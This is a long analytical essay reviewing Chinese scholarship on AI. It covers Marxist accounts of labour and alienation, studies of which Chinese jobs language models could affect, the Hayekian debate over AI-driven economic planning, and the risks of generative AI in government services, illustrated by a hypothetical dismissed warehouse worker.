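The research on model collapse is Wu's best evidence, though the danger is greatest when developers train on generated text without checking it, and they can reduce it by keeping human writing in the training data. The connection to capitalism is much looser. Wu shows that centralised knowledge and global capital have a similar structure, but a state company that trained one model for a whole country could narrow knowledge in the same way. Wu's remedies fit this reading, since they call for open source and less reliance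 on any one technology, model or source of data, and do not mention public ownership.

Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025) are less hopeful about open source. In *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度*, they argue that open-source communities resist capital's monopoly over what Marx called the general intellect, a society's shared knowledge as built into its machines. But they do not think these communities can break capital's control of the technology. Anyone can copy an open model, but training one still requires paying for chips.

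### Thinking as alienated labour

Alienation, in Marx, means that the products of people's own work come to rule them. As workers work harder, they make the owner richer and more powerful, and they begin to feel that their own activity is a service to someone else. Yan Ruifeng extends this idea from labour to thought in *Ethical Risks and Mitigation Paths of Generative AI* (2025). Yan teaches at the School of Marxism of Beijing University of Technology and writes about students in compulsory political education courses.

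According to Yan, students who ask AI to find, analyse and judge information hand over the steps by which they would have learned to think. Because the answer arrives at once, they never spend long enough on a question to work through its contradictions. Over time they lose the ability to monitor and correct their own reasoning. They become consumers of a product, estranged from their own capacity to think. Yan calls this an extension of alienated labour into cognition.

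Yan gives the example of software that might use students' facial expressions to judge how far they agree with a political point, then adjust the lesson. Yan objects that this assumes facial expressions closely reflect conviction. In another example, students scored on their participation may post often, fake emotional reactions and write moral reflections that match the expected answer.

The comparison with Marx is incomplete, however. Marx's worker has to sell labour to live and someone else owns the result, whereas a student who asks a chatbot for an essay chooses to do so and keeps the essay. Yan says little about who owns the systems. Wu's article links AI to ownership better. It describes a flywheel in which people's use of a model gives its developer more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. People's questions and corrections strengthen a company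 they do not control, which is much closer to what Marx meant.

Yan reports no measurements of students who use AI and students who do not, so the argument is a hypothesis about learning. The proposed remedies also have problems. Yan would teach students to attempt high-level innovation because AI can supposedly produce only the low-level kind, but that assumption is already out of date. Yan criticises software that reads emotions, yet recommends building emotion recognition into teaching systems. Yan also warns that algorithms standardise thought, but wants developers to embed Marxist concepts and the core socialist values, the official list of values for generated content, throughout the process. That might protect students from the Western values Yan finds in ChatGPT, which other writers treat as a form of "digital colonialism", but it would not make the students think more independently.

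### Di Dongsheng and work as a privilege

Most Marxist writers on AI and work end by describing a better society under socialism. Di Dongsheng, deputy dean of the School of International Studies at Renmin University, is gloomier. His September 2025 essay, translated as *China's AI Strategy*, is mainly about competition with the United States, but one section deals with institutions and jobs.

Di agrees that AI is bringing the abundance Marx expected from communism, but he doubts that new jobs will replace the ones it eliminates. Cars put coachmen out of work but created far more jobs for drivers, mechanics and road builders. He argues that AI will replace professions across the sciences and the humanities and create few new roles, because robots will build and repair other robots. He expects a degree to lose much of its value as AI makes knowledge easy to obtain. He also expects work to become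 a privilege, with most people contributing mainly by consuming and by giving others emotional support.

Di expects "distribution according to disruption" (按闹分配), a pun on the socialist slogan "distribution according to labour" (按劳分配), rather than the distribution according to need that Marx expected in an abundant society. In Di's account, the groups that most alarm the ruling class will get the largest subsidies, so everyone will learn to be disruptive.

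Di includes China in his criticism. He expects humanity to divide into people who control AI and people it controls, and says the gap between the two groups' living conditions shows whether a country is truly socialist, openly capitalist or only pretending to be socialist. Di's version is much easier to test than Yang's because he judges the system by how people live, whereas Yang starts with ownership and infers how income will be shared.

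He calls his view of higher education a "strong hunch" and gives no data for the claim that few new jobs will appear. Chen Yongwei thought in 2023 that earlier technological revolutions had created enough jobs to replace those they destroyed, and that the main difficulty was retraining people for the new ones. Yang, who expects heavy job losses, concedes there is no clear evidence yet that AI has reduced the total number of jobs.

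### Which Chinese jobs AI could affect

The most detailed Chinese study is Chen, Ge and colleagues' *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023), published in *China Economic Review* in 2025. They gave descriptions of 1,606 occupations from the official dictionary to three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the Chinese models InternLM and GLM. They asked each model whether a worker with a system like ChatGPT could do the job in half the time without losing quality. A full yes scored 1, partial grades scored 0.5 and a no scored 0. Each model scored every occupation eight times, and the team averaged the results.

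Exposure was highest for teachers, finance professionals and people in publishing and culture, and low in farming, mining, manufacturing and construction. Better-paid occupations were more exposed, as were those in which experience raises pay most. Younger workers also appeared more exposed, but the team inferred this from the industries that employ them.

The broad pattern deserves more trust than any single score. GLM's average score was 0.44 and InternLM's was 0.18, and the models' scores for individual occupations were only weakly correlated (0.19 to 0.29). The correlations were higher once the team had grouped the occupations into 63 categories, and the combined scores then had a correlation of 0.65 with human experts' ratings. The exposure scores also don't show whether an employer will dismiss people or ask more of them, and they reflect what language models could do in 2023.

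Even so, the study doesn't fit well with Yang's expectation that routine, middle-skilled jobs will disappear while a "labour aristocracy" of highly skilled workers prospers. Chen and colleagues found the greatest exposure in non-routine analytical work, which is the kind of work this aristocracy does. Chen Yongwei's forecast fits their results better. The exposed group may also be smaller in China than in rich countries. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* (2026) roughly estimates that 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that require physical presence, against 47% in the United States.

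China's policy advisers have nonetheless become much more worried about jobs. Matt Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* (2026) reports two exercises in which he asked about a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks over the coming decade. Jobs ranked sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the exercises very unscientific, and with so few participants, replacing a handful of them could change the order. But official documents moved in the same direction. In 2024 a government-backed framework on AI risks said only that AI was changing traditional views of employment, while the 2025 version said that labour was losing value as a factor of production and that demand for traditional labour was falling significantly.

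Several people in the policy community separately told Sheehan that a dispute in Wuhan had helped change officials' minds. In June 2024, as Baidu was expanding its driverless taxis, a taxi company in the city wrote a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. The letter spread widely online, particularly after one of Baidu's cars hit a pedestrian. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by booking cars and cancelling them, but found no record of it. If public anger did persuade the leadership, the case fits Di's idea of "distribution according to disruption".

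### Does public ownership protect workers?

State employment protects people who already have it. Some experts estimate that about 50 million people are on government-funded payrolls, according to ChinaTalk. Those with a post in the official staffing quota almost never lose it, although much of their work is drafting formulaic documents that AI can write. A former Communist Youth League organiser said that by the end of 2025 staff were using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for more than 80% of their speeches and meeting reports. The posts survived because the Party also relies on these people to manage relations with the public and between agencies.

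Outside that group, ownership has been a poor guide. State-owned enterprises belonged to the whole people between 1998 and 2001, as they do now, but the government had them lay off 25 million workers in those years. The social insurance system gives better benefits to state employees than to private ones and leaves many gig workers and rural residents poorly covered. Selena Guo, who studies technology and society at the consultancy China Policy, told ChinaTalk that the system does little to redistribute income.

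Unions offer no stronger protection. Yang points out that the official federation, the only legal union organisation, has set up wage talks with 12 large platform companies, covering 17.8 million workers. But company unions often act more like personnel departments. When workers in Shenzhen tried to organise independently in 2018, the authorities jailed some of them. Eli Friedman, a sociologist at Cornell who studies the federation, says the state tells federation officials to represent workers but forbids them to confront management or lead a strike.

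Labour law has done more to help workers. In December 2025 a Beijing arbitration panel ruled that replacing someone with AI does not by itself justify dismissal, because adopting AI is the company's own choice. In April 2026 a Hangzhou court sided with a quality inspector at a financial technology company. The company had said AI could do the job, tried to cut the employee's monthly pay from 25,000 yuan to 15,000, and fired the employee for refusing. It had to pay more than 260,000 yuan. These rulings helped the workers without changing ownership, but Chinese courts follow the Party's priorities, so their rulings could change if those priorities do.

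Yang's theory differs most from Party policy on basic income. Yang says socialist China faces no institutional obstacles to it. But Xi warned in a 2021 speech against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism", and by spring 2026 the government's plans consisted mainly of assessing risks to employment, retraining workers and making layoffs harder. Sheehan noticed that a *People's Daily* commentary called lifelong learning part of a "safety net" without proposing any cash transfers.

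A Marxist can reply that public ownership makes redistribution possible but was never supposed to guarantee it. Yang says that profits become a basic income only through suitable policies and institutions, and relies on the Party to supply them. On this view, the layoffs of the late 1990s came from a turn towards the market, and gig workers lack protection because private platforms employ them. Chen Mingsheng expects the public share of the economy to grow only gradually, so present failings may be part of a transition. Yang also cites research by Thomas Piketty and others which found that inequality has grown more slowly in China than in the United States because a large share of China's wealth is public.

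The reply has some force, because a government with large assets has more ways to pay people. But it makes the outcome depend mainly on whoever directs the state, the subject on which the Marxist authors say least. Varoufakis, who is sympathetic to them, asks whether the Chinese state would use automation to free people or produce a "parasitic elite" that enriches itself. Blaming every bad result on the capitalism that remains in China also makes the theory very hard to refute.

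A fairer test would compare what state and private firms do with their staff and profits after they adopt AI. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi, economists at Peking University, reviewed the evidence in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等?* (August 2026). They concluded that AI's effect on inequality depends on whether firms actually adopt it, which tasks it replaces or improves, workers' skills, how companies reorganise, and institutions and markets. They called for better measures of adoption and more research on young people in entry-level jobs.

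## The dispute over Hayek: whether AI can replace the market

Public ownership would settle who collects the profits from AI, but not how the owners decide what to produce. Some Chinese scholars think AI could solve that problem by giving planners the information that earlier planned economies lacked. Economists who favour markets reply with an argument that the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek published in 1945.

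### A shortage of tin

Hayek was answering Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. He replied that no board could have that information, an objection known as the knowledge problem. Much of the information is knowledge of a particular time and place, such as which machine overheats in summer or why regular customers have stopped buying something. People rarely write such knowledge down, and it soon goes out of date.

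Hayek used tin to show how prices let people coordinate without any one person knowing all the relevant facts. In this version, with invented figures, mines supply 100 tonnes a month at 200 yuan a kilogram, and three firms buy all of it.

| Buyer | Tonnes a month | Most it would pay per kg | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics maker | 50 | 1,000 yuan | None |
| Can maker | 20 | 230 yuan | Aluminium |
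| Ornament maker | 30 | 210 yuan | Resin |

A flood closes a mine and supply falls to 70 tonnes. The buyers compete for what is left until the price reaches 220 yuan. The ornament maker, who doesn't need to know about the flood, switches to resin, and this frees exactly the 30 tonnes that were lost. The other two firms pay a little more and carry on. The higher price may also lead a scrap dealer to start recovering tin from old circuit boards, a source that nobody had counted.

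A planner who had this table could reach the same result in seconds by cutting off the least valuable use. But the maximum prices are very hard to find out. The ornament maker may not know its own limit until more expensive tin forces it to try resin. It also has a reason to lie, because a firm that gets its tin from a planner benefits from exaggerating its needs. In a market, exaggerating would mean paying 220 yuan for something worth 210. So a planner has to compute the plan, obtain the knowledge it requires, and work under incentives that keep everyone honest, including the planner. AI might solve one of these problems without solving the others.

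### Feng Xiang's case for planning

The Tsinghua legal scholar Feng Xiang made the best-known Chinese case for AI planning in a short 2018 essay, *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*. He shares the Marxists' fear that a few private owners, whom he calls "data billionaires", will take the gains from automation, and he thinks the state has to step in once industry no longer employs most people. He would therefore bar individuals and private companies from exclusive control of the most advanced AI, much as states keep nuclear weapons out of private hands.

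He also argues that AI can process huge amounts of information through feedback loops, which makes it the first real alternative to market signals and may make possible a planned economy "that actually works". He thinks China is well placed because the state already monitors companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

In 2018 the Fudan economist Kou Zonglai published an essay titled *AI已经到来,共产主义还会远吗?* ("AI has arrived, can communism be far off?"), though he warned readers that much of it was guesswork. The same year, He Da'an and Yang Yijun suggested that big data could allocate resources precisely enough to make planning possible.

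Feng's claim about ownership does not depend on his claim about planning. A state could own every large model, pay citizens an income from the profits and still let prices allocate resources. Feng at one point refers to a "planned market economy", which suggests something short of abolishing prices. He says very little about planning, and does not explain where the data would come from once planners had replaced market signals, or how planners would learn what people thought of a product that did not yet exist. Prabhat Katyayan Mishra, who reviewed Feng's book *I am Alpha* for the Harvard-Yenching Institute, found "a naive sanguinity" in his picture of a state that owns AI and shares out the abundance.

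### Can a planner compute?

Hayek also doubted that any one mind could process all the relevant information, and this is now the weakest part of his argument. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig of the Harvard Society of Fellows, models how AI changes the balance between central and local control.

Their example is a café chain with a headquarters and local managers. Contracts cannot cover every eventuality, so a manager's effort to learn the neighbourhood's tastes depends partly on what the manager could earn if the partnership broke down. Managers who own their cafés could carry on alone, which gives them more reason to learn those tastes. A headquarters that owns the cafés can coordinate them, which makes everyone's effort more productive.

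Two numbers capture this trade-off. λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs the cafés together. α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the value of that effort that the manager could realise without headquarters. With two managers, and leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, central ownership gives each manager an incentive proportional to λ/6, and local ownership gives 1/6 + α/2. The fractions come from the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. Headquarters' own incentives are at least as strong when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certainly better when

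λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

They then limit how many cafés headquarters can process at once. With *N* cafés and capacity for *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, central control is guaranteed to be better if λ is above 6.2 when headquarters can handle only two cafés, or above about 1.24 when AI lets it handle all ten. It may also be better at lower values of λ.

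Companies were moving in this direction long before language models. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies ran software at its headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop stocked. These firms show that central control can work inside a market, since they planned on a large scale but bought and sold goods at market prices and could go bankrupt if they planned badly.

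Even the economist Xu Chenggang, one of the firmest Chinese opponents of planning, concedes most of the point about computation. In *人工智能、工业革命与制度* (2018), he allows that planners could manage production and distribution if technology stopped changing and the world only made what it already makes.

A fair test would give an AI system every relevant order, stock level and price from before a real disruption, such as a port closure. The system would reallocate supplies, and researchers would compare the cost of its plan with the cost of what firms actually did. If the system did well, the test would show that planners could compute an allocation, but not whether they could have collected the data without the market that generated them.

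### Can a planner obtain the knowledge?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also put Hayek's point about local knowledge into their model. If the manager cannot pass on an understanding of the neighbourhood, headquarters gains nothing from owning the café, and local ownership is always better. But AI can now put much of that understanding into a form a company can store and copy. It digitises old records, learns the habits of skilled workers from transcripts and recordings, and finds patterns that no person would notice. Once headquarters can obtain the knowledge, the coordination argument applies again and control tends to move to the centre. They expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

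Heng-fu Zou (2025) gives the fullest recent Hayekian answer in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, working paper 808 in a series at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing. The series dates the paper to April 2025, but Zou discusses a chapter by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig from September 2025, so the text was probably written later. One catalogue lists Zou's affiliation as the World Bank.

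Zou accepts that AI improves data collection, prediction, monitoring and logistics, which strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, and that it may also make larger firms efficient. But Zou reads Hayek as arguing mainly that the knowledge that matters is scattered, hard to put into words, tied to circumstances and incentives, and directed at the future. Often nobody has it until somebody acts. Hayek's objection was therefore about more than planners' lack of computing power. Collecting data and making predictions is not the same as having or discovering this knowledge, and simulated prices differ from market prices because no one has risked property, profit or loss on them.

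In the tin example, sales records show what the ornament maker bought at 200 yuan, but the maker has never faced a price of 220. A model might predict the maker's response from data on similar firms, but if no firm has ever made ornaments from resin, there is no such data and somebody has to try it. A planner could run a simulation and announce a price of 220 yuan, but would not find out whether that price was right unless the ornament maker actually had to pay it.

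This argument is most convincing for new products and least convincing for routine ones, since most of what a supermarket sells next week will resemble what it sold last week. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect decisions that are hard to centralise to become a smaller part of the economy, although they accept that local decisions may keep an advantage in periods of turbulence and innovation. Xu Chenggang, who takes the opposite side, reaches much the same position in his concession about frozen technology. The two sides mainly disagree about how much of an economy is changing at any one time.

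Xu Chenggang also argues that planning by big data would destroy the data it relies on. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent know what consumers want because consumers choose and pay. If the market were abolished, their records would stop reflecting demand as soon as products changed. The Peking University economist Zhang Weiying makes the same argument in a 2024 book, quoted by the blog Cafe Hayek (2025). If everyone follows government decrees, he writes, "big data itself will disappear". In *数字经济的微观基础* (2023), Zhu Haijiu and Wang Dongliang of Zhejiang Gongshang University make a related objection to He Da'an and Yang Yijun, saying that such work overlooks the people who create the data and that entrepreneurs need market prices to judge what data are worth.

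The argument works against a planner who decides everything. It is much weaker against a state that plans investment but lets people spend their wages as they like, because their purchases would still produce data. This arrangement is closer to Feng's "planned market economy" and to China's economy. Its planners would know how many cans and ornaments people bought, but would lack a real price for the tin in them.

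Xu Chenggang adds that some information never becomes data. He uses "soft data" for information that no instrument can measure or pass on, such as an investor's feel for whether an entrepreneur will persist. Some of his examples are weak. He wrote that nobody could build a sensor for smell, but electronic noses that recognise particular odours already existed. AI has moved the boundary between soft and hard data a long way since 2018, but his argument requires only that some important information stay soft.

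### Entrepreneurs and the undetermined future

Zhang, one of China's most controversial economists, goes further than Hayek. In *聚焦张维迎*, Li Chunli and colleagues (2018) contrast his faith in free markets with the mainstream Chinese emphasis on government leadership. They place him close to the Austrian school, the tradition of Hayek and his teacher Ludwig von Mises.

Zhang (2025), in *未来的本质*, contrasts the economy with the weather. Whether it will rain tomorrow already depends on conditions today, so more data improve the forecast. A society's future depends on choices that people have not made yet, some of them in response to one another. Zhang concludes that this future is path-dependent but not determined by its path, and that no amount of data about the past can reveal it. He sees AI as a statistical machine that summarises the past, and entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk as outliers who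 imagine things that do not exist and then build them. World income per head hardly changed for 2.5 million years, so a forecaster who fitted a trend in 1800 would have missed the growth that followed.

He also claims that an AI trained 500 years ago would have answered that the sun goes round the earth, and that one trained 120 years ago could not have produced the theory of relativity. These examples are weak evidence now that AI systems have produced original results in mathematics and science. The point about choices people have not yet made still holds. A computer can check a proof by itself, but whether a new product is worth making depends on what customers do when they see it.

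Entrepreneurs, including Musk, cannot know the future any more than a machine can, and most new firms that guess wrong disappear. The advantage of a market is that many people can back different guesses with their own money. An AI system could advise one of those people, or even make guesses of its own, without contradicting Hayek's argument. Zhang comes close to saying this when he notes that models trained on the same data give very similar answers, whereas people differ. He also admits that his own forecast about AI is the kind he says must fail.

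Chen Yuyu, another Peking University economist, thinks AI makes markets more necessary. In his essay *价格理论的复归* ("The Return of Price Theory"), on which the blogger aritang has published detailed English notes, he argues that as AI makes thinking, prototyping and matching cheap, the hard question becomes which of a million possible products deserve money and attention. Consumers often do not know what they want until they see a product and its price, so society finds out through profits and losses. He estimates that an AI company with revenue of $2 trillion could last only if its customers created $20–40 trillion of new value. Nobody can list in advance the uses that would create this value, so he wants governments to keep markets open through competition law, free entry and rules that let people take their data elsewhere.

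The notes object that AI can distort prices themselves, a problem Hayek did not have to face. Suppose the tin seller's software works out the most each buyer will pay and charges the electronics maker 1,000 yuan and the can maker 230. The tin still goes to the same firms, but a scrap dealer or a rival mine can no longer tell from a single price how scarce it is. Sellers can also use AI to create the desires they then satisfy, so genuine demand and dependency look the same in the sales figures.

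Whether AI can match the market's knowledge is easier to test on new products than on whole economies. Researchers could ask an AI system to forecast sales before launch and compare its accuracy with that of firms' and investors' bets, both in markets with plentiful past data and in markets with little. They could also study price controls. If Xu Chenggang is right, a model trained on market data should lose accuracy after a government freezes prices, and lose it fastest where products change most. If the model stayed accurate for years, Feng's case would look much stronger.

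### Would a planner have the right incentives?

Zou warns that comprehensive AI planning would give people reasons to hide the truth and to chase whatever the system measures. Xu Chenggang gives the example of the famine during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign of 1958 to 1960. He argues that a basic cause was that information could not travel, for institutional rather than technical reasons. He says the same applies to big data, because the data will not contain opinions that people are not allowed to express, and people who do not trust the state or a company with their privacy withhold information or mislead.

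AI could help the planner here. Satellites could measure a harvest without relying on reports from the officials whose careers depended on it, but they can't measure how much the ornament maker needs its tin.

Accurate data would not help if the planner wanted the wrong thing. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, makes this point in a 2023 Project Syndicate column, using the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information, and he used it to take as much grain as possible. Acemoglu therefore considers "AI socialism" only a superficial challenge to Hayek. Even a well-meaning planner would need a goal to give the AI. Xu Chenggang observes that a firm aims at profit and an army at victory, while the goal of a national economy is the welfare of everyone in it, which nobody knows how to specify.

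Innovation raises a further difficulty. Inventors usually lack money, and in a market they can try one venture capitalist after another, each of whom risks capital on their own judgement. An official may suffer for funding a failure but will probably never hear again about a great invention they turned down.

Several of Feng's critics share his worry about private power. Acemoglu thinks AI poses a different and deeper challenge to Hayek, because a few corporations that centralise information now lead the technology, and much of humanity might end up getting its information from one model. He wants regulation to protect decentralisation, although Hayek is usually cited against regulation. Zou describes the paper's position as opposed to monopoly over social knowledge, not to AI. Xu Chenggang, in the shorter English essay *Understanding AI from Historical Lessons* (2018), warns that both governments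 and monopolistic companies may use big data to replace the market and control society.

These critics think a state that owned all AI would be the largest monopoly of all. Feng replies that only a strong and stable state can keep such a technology safe. He offers no remedy if that state serves its own interests, although, according to Mishra, one chapter of Feng's book discusses how hard it is to hold the executive to account in China.

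Xiang Shuai, an economist who runs her own research centre on the digital economy, describes an arrangement somewhere between the two. Hayek thought of the market as a spontaneous order, which nobody designed. In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in BiMBA Business School's *New Markets and New Paradigms in the Age of AI* (2026), she said that platforms had turned the market into a "designed spontaneous order". Buyers and sellers still choose, but the platform's data, algorithms and rules now help determine who finds whom. She expects AI agents to go further, because users will state a need and leave the search to the software. Her calls for fair rule-making, transparent data and clear responsibility are sensible, but a company that profits from the rules it writes will not meet them without pressure from a regulator or a rival.

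AI may also weaken people's reasons to learn, whoever owns it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation can discourage investment in skills. In a formal model, Acemoglu and co-authors (2026) show that if AI advice is accurate enough, and people readily cut back their own effort in response, an economy's general knowledge can eventually vanish. A café manager who only follows instructions stops paying attention to the neighbourhood, so headquarters has less local knowledge to learn from.

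Researchers could test planners' incentives by comparing local officials' figures with measurements the officials do not control, such as satellite images or electricity use, before and after a system starts to allocate money by those figures. A widening gap would support Zou. For private AI, researchers could check whether new suppliers keep entering the market and whether fees fall as costs do. They could also compare how long state-funded and private projects continue after their own data show that they have failed, since a planner can keep going for as long as the state is willing to pay, while a private investor has to stop when the money runs out.

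## The state-governance view: AI inside government

Most Chinese specialists in politics and public administration write about more modest uses of AI than planning an economy, such as answering citizens' questions, drafting documents and advising the officials who decide cases. They worry that these uses could leak data, leave nobody responsible for mistakes, or shift power from public offices to software companies. Fewer ask what the government might do with the same software.

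### What "state governance" means

State governance (国家治理) is the official and academic term for how the Party-state runs the country. In November 2013 the Party's Central Committee set the goal of modernising China's "state governance system and governance capacity". Xi Jinping explained that the system is the set of institutions for managing the country under the Party's leadership, and capacity is the ability to use them. *Characteristics and Approaches of National Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* defines state governance more simply as the state's management and coordination.

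In English-language political science, "governance" often means that a government shares its work with companies, charities and residents. Chinese authors mention such partners too, but they usually assume that the Party-state directs them. *中国式治理现代化视域下的人工智能治理* (Zhang Hui, Zeng Xiong and Liu Peng, 2023) describes AI governance as a joint effort by government, society and the market, and as an important part of modernising state governance. This literature therefore treats AI as both an object and a tool of state governance.

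The second role tends to come first, because a scholar can recommend raising the state's capacity without discussing who should hold power. Governments also have plenty of work for the software. CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023), from a think tank under the industry ministry, uses Beijing's 12345 hotline as an example. Calls to the hotline rose from 11.04 million in 2020 to 75.92 million in 2022, when 88% of them, or about 183,000 a day, were simple enquiries. CAICT counted at least 56 companies that had put large models into Chinese government services, and hoped that the models would free junior officials from "endless paperwork".

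Official support has grown since. In the China Daily article *Generative AI facilitates smart governance*, Song (2025) called the technology a "game-changer" for government. According to *数字政府2.0* (2026), an Alibaba Cloud sales presentation, the current five-year plan calls for safe, steady and orderly deployment of large models in government. Wang Yu (2025), of the Liaoning provincial Party school, complains in *生成式人工智能赋能基层治理的实践逻辑研究* that many studies focus on efficiency and smoother procedures and neglect the deeper risks.

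### A worker asks for help

Shenzhen's *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*, a list of AI projects for city departments, includes a system for labour disputes. One part would serve about 500,000 workers, employers and their representatives. It would give legal advice around the clock, find similar cases, explain the procedure and draft arbitration papers. The other part would monitor risks and help officials control "key cases".

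Suppose an employer dismisses a warehouse worker without severance pay, and she opens this service on her phone. She types in her name, her employer, her wage and the illness she thinks was the real reason for her dismissal.

The first risk is to users' data. In *ChatGPT 模型引入我国数字政府建设* (2023), Zhou Zhibo, a legal scholar at Tianjin University of Finance and Economics, examines what would happen if the Chinese government adopted ChatGPT. Zhou warns that a company might collect more data than it needs, combine them for purposes unknown to the government or the user, keep them indefinitely or leak them. Working with the government would also make the collection look legitimate. At the national level, Zhou fears for data sovereignty, a state's control over its own data, if a foreign supplier handles information about essential services.

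Government departments are now much less likely to use a foreign supplier. OpenAI had not opened its programming interface to China when Zhou wrote, and by March 2025, as Wang Xingfu of Fudan University noted in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*, some government systems already used the Chinese model DeepSeek. Since October 2025, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning agency, have instructed departments to use only models filed with the regulator for general tasks such as answering questions. But a Chinese company can leak the worker's medical details just as easily.

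Zhou would sort government data into three grades. The model could never use state secrets or private personal information, could use companies' trade secrets only with their consent, and could use everything else freely. This would protect the worker's privacy, but it would make the service useless to her because her wage and illness are private. A workable rule would have to let the system read such details for her case and prevent anyone from using them for anything else. Zhou's other proposal, clearer notice before users consent, is closer to this, but the worker can hardly refuse if the chatbot is the only quick way to get help.

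The next risk is a wrong answer. Another Shenzhen list, *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, sets an accuracy target of more than 90% for a general assistant that would handle requests during the chat. If each answer had a 90% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, a person who asked five questions would have a 59% chance of getting five correct answers. Suppose the chatbot tells the worker that she has three years to file, the usual limit for civil claims in China. If she believes it, she may lose her claim, because the limit for labour arbitration is one year.

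Zhou expects a chatbot to put citizens and the government on an equal footing because it explains the law patiently in ordinary language. Zhou cites a 2020 finding that only 22% of local governments' open-data platforms offered features such as translation, accessible browsing or conversation. A chatbot might well be easier to talk to than an impatient clerk, but a friendly tone gives citizens no more power over the outcome and could make them more likely to believe a wrong deadline.

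To address this risk, the regulators require departments to warn users about the model's limits, label its output and have a system for reviewing what it tells the public. Departments can choose among human checks, automatic controls and comparing several models' answers. Comparison works only if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on similar texts may all give the same wrong deadline.

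### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose she does file in time. The software sorts her case, drafts a summary and recommends a decision to an official. Zhou worries that a model brought in to assist officials will in practice make the decisions, breaking the chain of responsibility. Officials can blame the software, and the company that supplies it cannot bear administrative responsibility because it is not a public body.

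Zhou's example is a 2018 British scandal in which women missed breast cancer screening. By Zhou's account, the health service, the public health agency and Hitachi Consulting, which maintained the software, each blamed the others for an "algorithm error". The case did not involve language models, but the problem of three organisations sharing one system is the same.

Zhou's remedy is to give the government the main responsibility. Officials would be responsible for vetting a supplier before they sign a contract and for checking the model's results before they act on them. The company would owe compensation under its contract, and the government could end the contract or bar the company from future ones. Fu (2024), in *On the Risks in Applying GAI in Digital Government Construction*, also gives the government the main responsibility and adds regular reviews of whether the rules work.

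This is the best of Zhou's remedies, because the worker would no longer have to find out which part of the system failed. But it doesn't cover every mistake, because Zhou attaches responsibility to administrative decisions. If the chatbot's wrong deadline had stopped the worker from filing, there would have been no decision for her to challenge. The remedy also needs a rule making the government responsible for its chatbot's advice.

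Checking results also takes time. An official who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is enough to read a summary but probably not to find what it left out. The regulators insist that models play only a "supportive" role, but they set no staffing level or minimum review time. They do require departments to keep and audit logs, so an auditor could check how often officials reject recommendations and identify those who almost never do, and who are therefore probably not deciding much themselves.

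Zhou's third worry is that government will lose its public character. A profit-seeking company that supplies software for public services might gain more influence over citizens than the offices it serves have. For instance, the supplier might also sell personnel software to the worker's former employer. Zhou proposes state-led research to build public alternatives, and wants the models to follow the core socialist values. Public research would remove the supplier's profit motive, but it wouldn't make the recommendation easier to challenge.

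Zhou argues that treating citizens' data rights as defences against the state is no longer enough when companies do the harm, so the state must also protect citizens from companies. The legislature would prevent risks, regulators would punish violations, and courts would make it easier to sue by presuming the company at fault and allowing collective cases. These measures suit a company that sells the worker's data, but they are much weaker against a government office that misuses it, because the office is both the company's partner and part of the state that is supposed to protect her. In this part of the argument, Zhou protects only the company from excessive state power, saying that regulators should respect its freedom to do business.

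### Frameworks for the whole of government

Liu Yinxi and Wu Jingyang (2025), in *Application Prospects, Potential Risks, and Prevention Mechanisms of Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence*, sort similar risks into a general framework with three headings, technology, institution and value. They name six risks and seven preventive measures. The table matches each risk with the closest of their measures and applies it to the warehouse worker.

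| Risk | Closest measures | What would change for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | Research on security technology | Her medical details are less likely to leak |
| Over-reliance on technology | Better digital skills for officials | An official is more likely to notice a wrong deadline |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Algorithms that people can interpret | Someone could find out whether the software favours employers |
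| Missing accountability | Stronger accountability systems | She has an office to complain about |
| Weaker public authority | Better leadership systems and an end to "algorithmic bureaucracy" | Officials keep the final decision |
| Threats to social security | Regulation that is "inclusive and prudent" | Hard to say, because the measure is so general |

The first two measures are useful but limited. Interpretable algorithms would help with discrimination only if someone outside the office could examine them. Measures that protect public authority address the risk that officials will have too little of it, so they do nothing for a citizen whom officials treat badly.

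Hu Dengfeng and colleagues (2025) use the same three headings in *人工智能时代政府适应性治理研究*. They recommend flexible legislation, new forms of organisation and an emphasis on fairness and transparency. They also argue that China already has its own way of governing technology, which is to absorb it into the state governance system instead of treating it as an outside force. That may be a fair description of how the government works, but whether this approach protects people depends on how well the state governance system treats them.

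*GenAI模型在公共治理中的风险预判与应对策略* (Liu Wei, 2024), written at the Zhejiang Party school, adds conflicts of values and ideology to the list of risks. Liu proposes balancing interests, regulating the technology more strictly and improving the law, but does not settle whose interests should take priority when they conflict.

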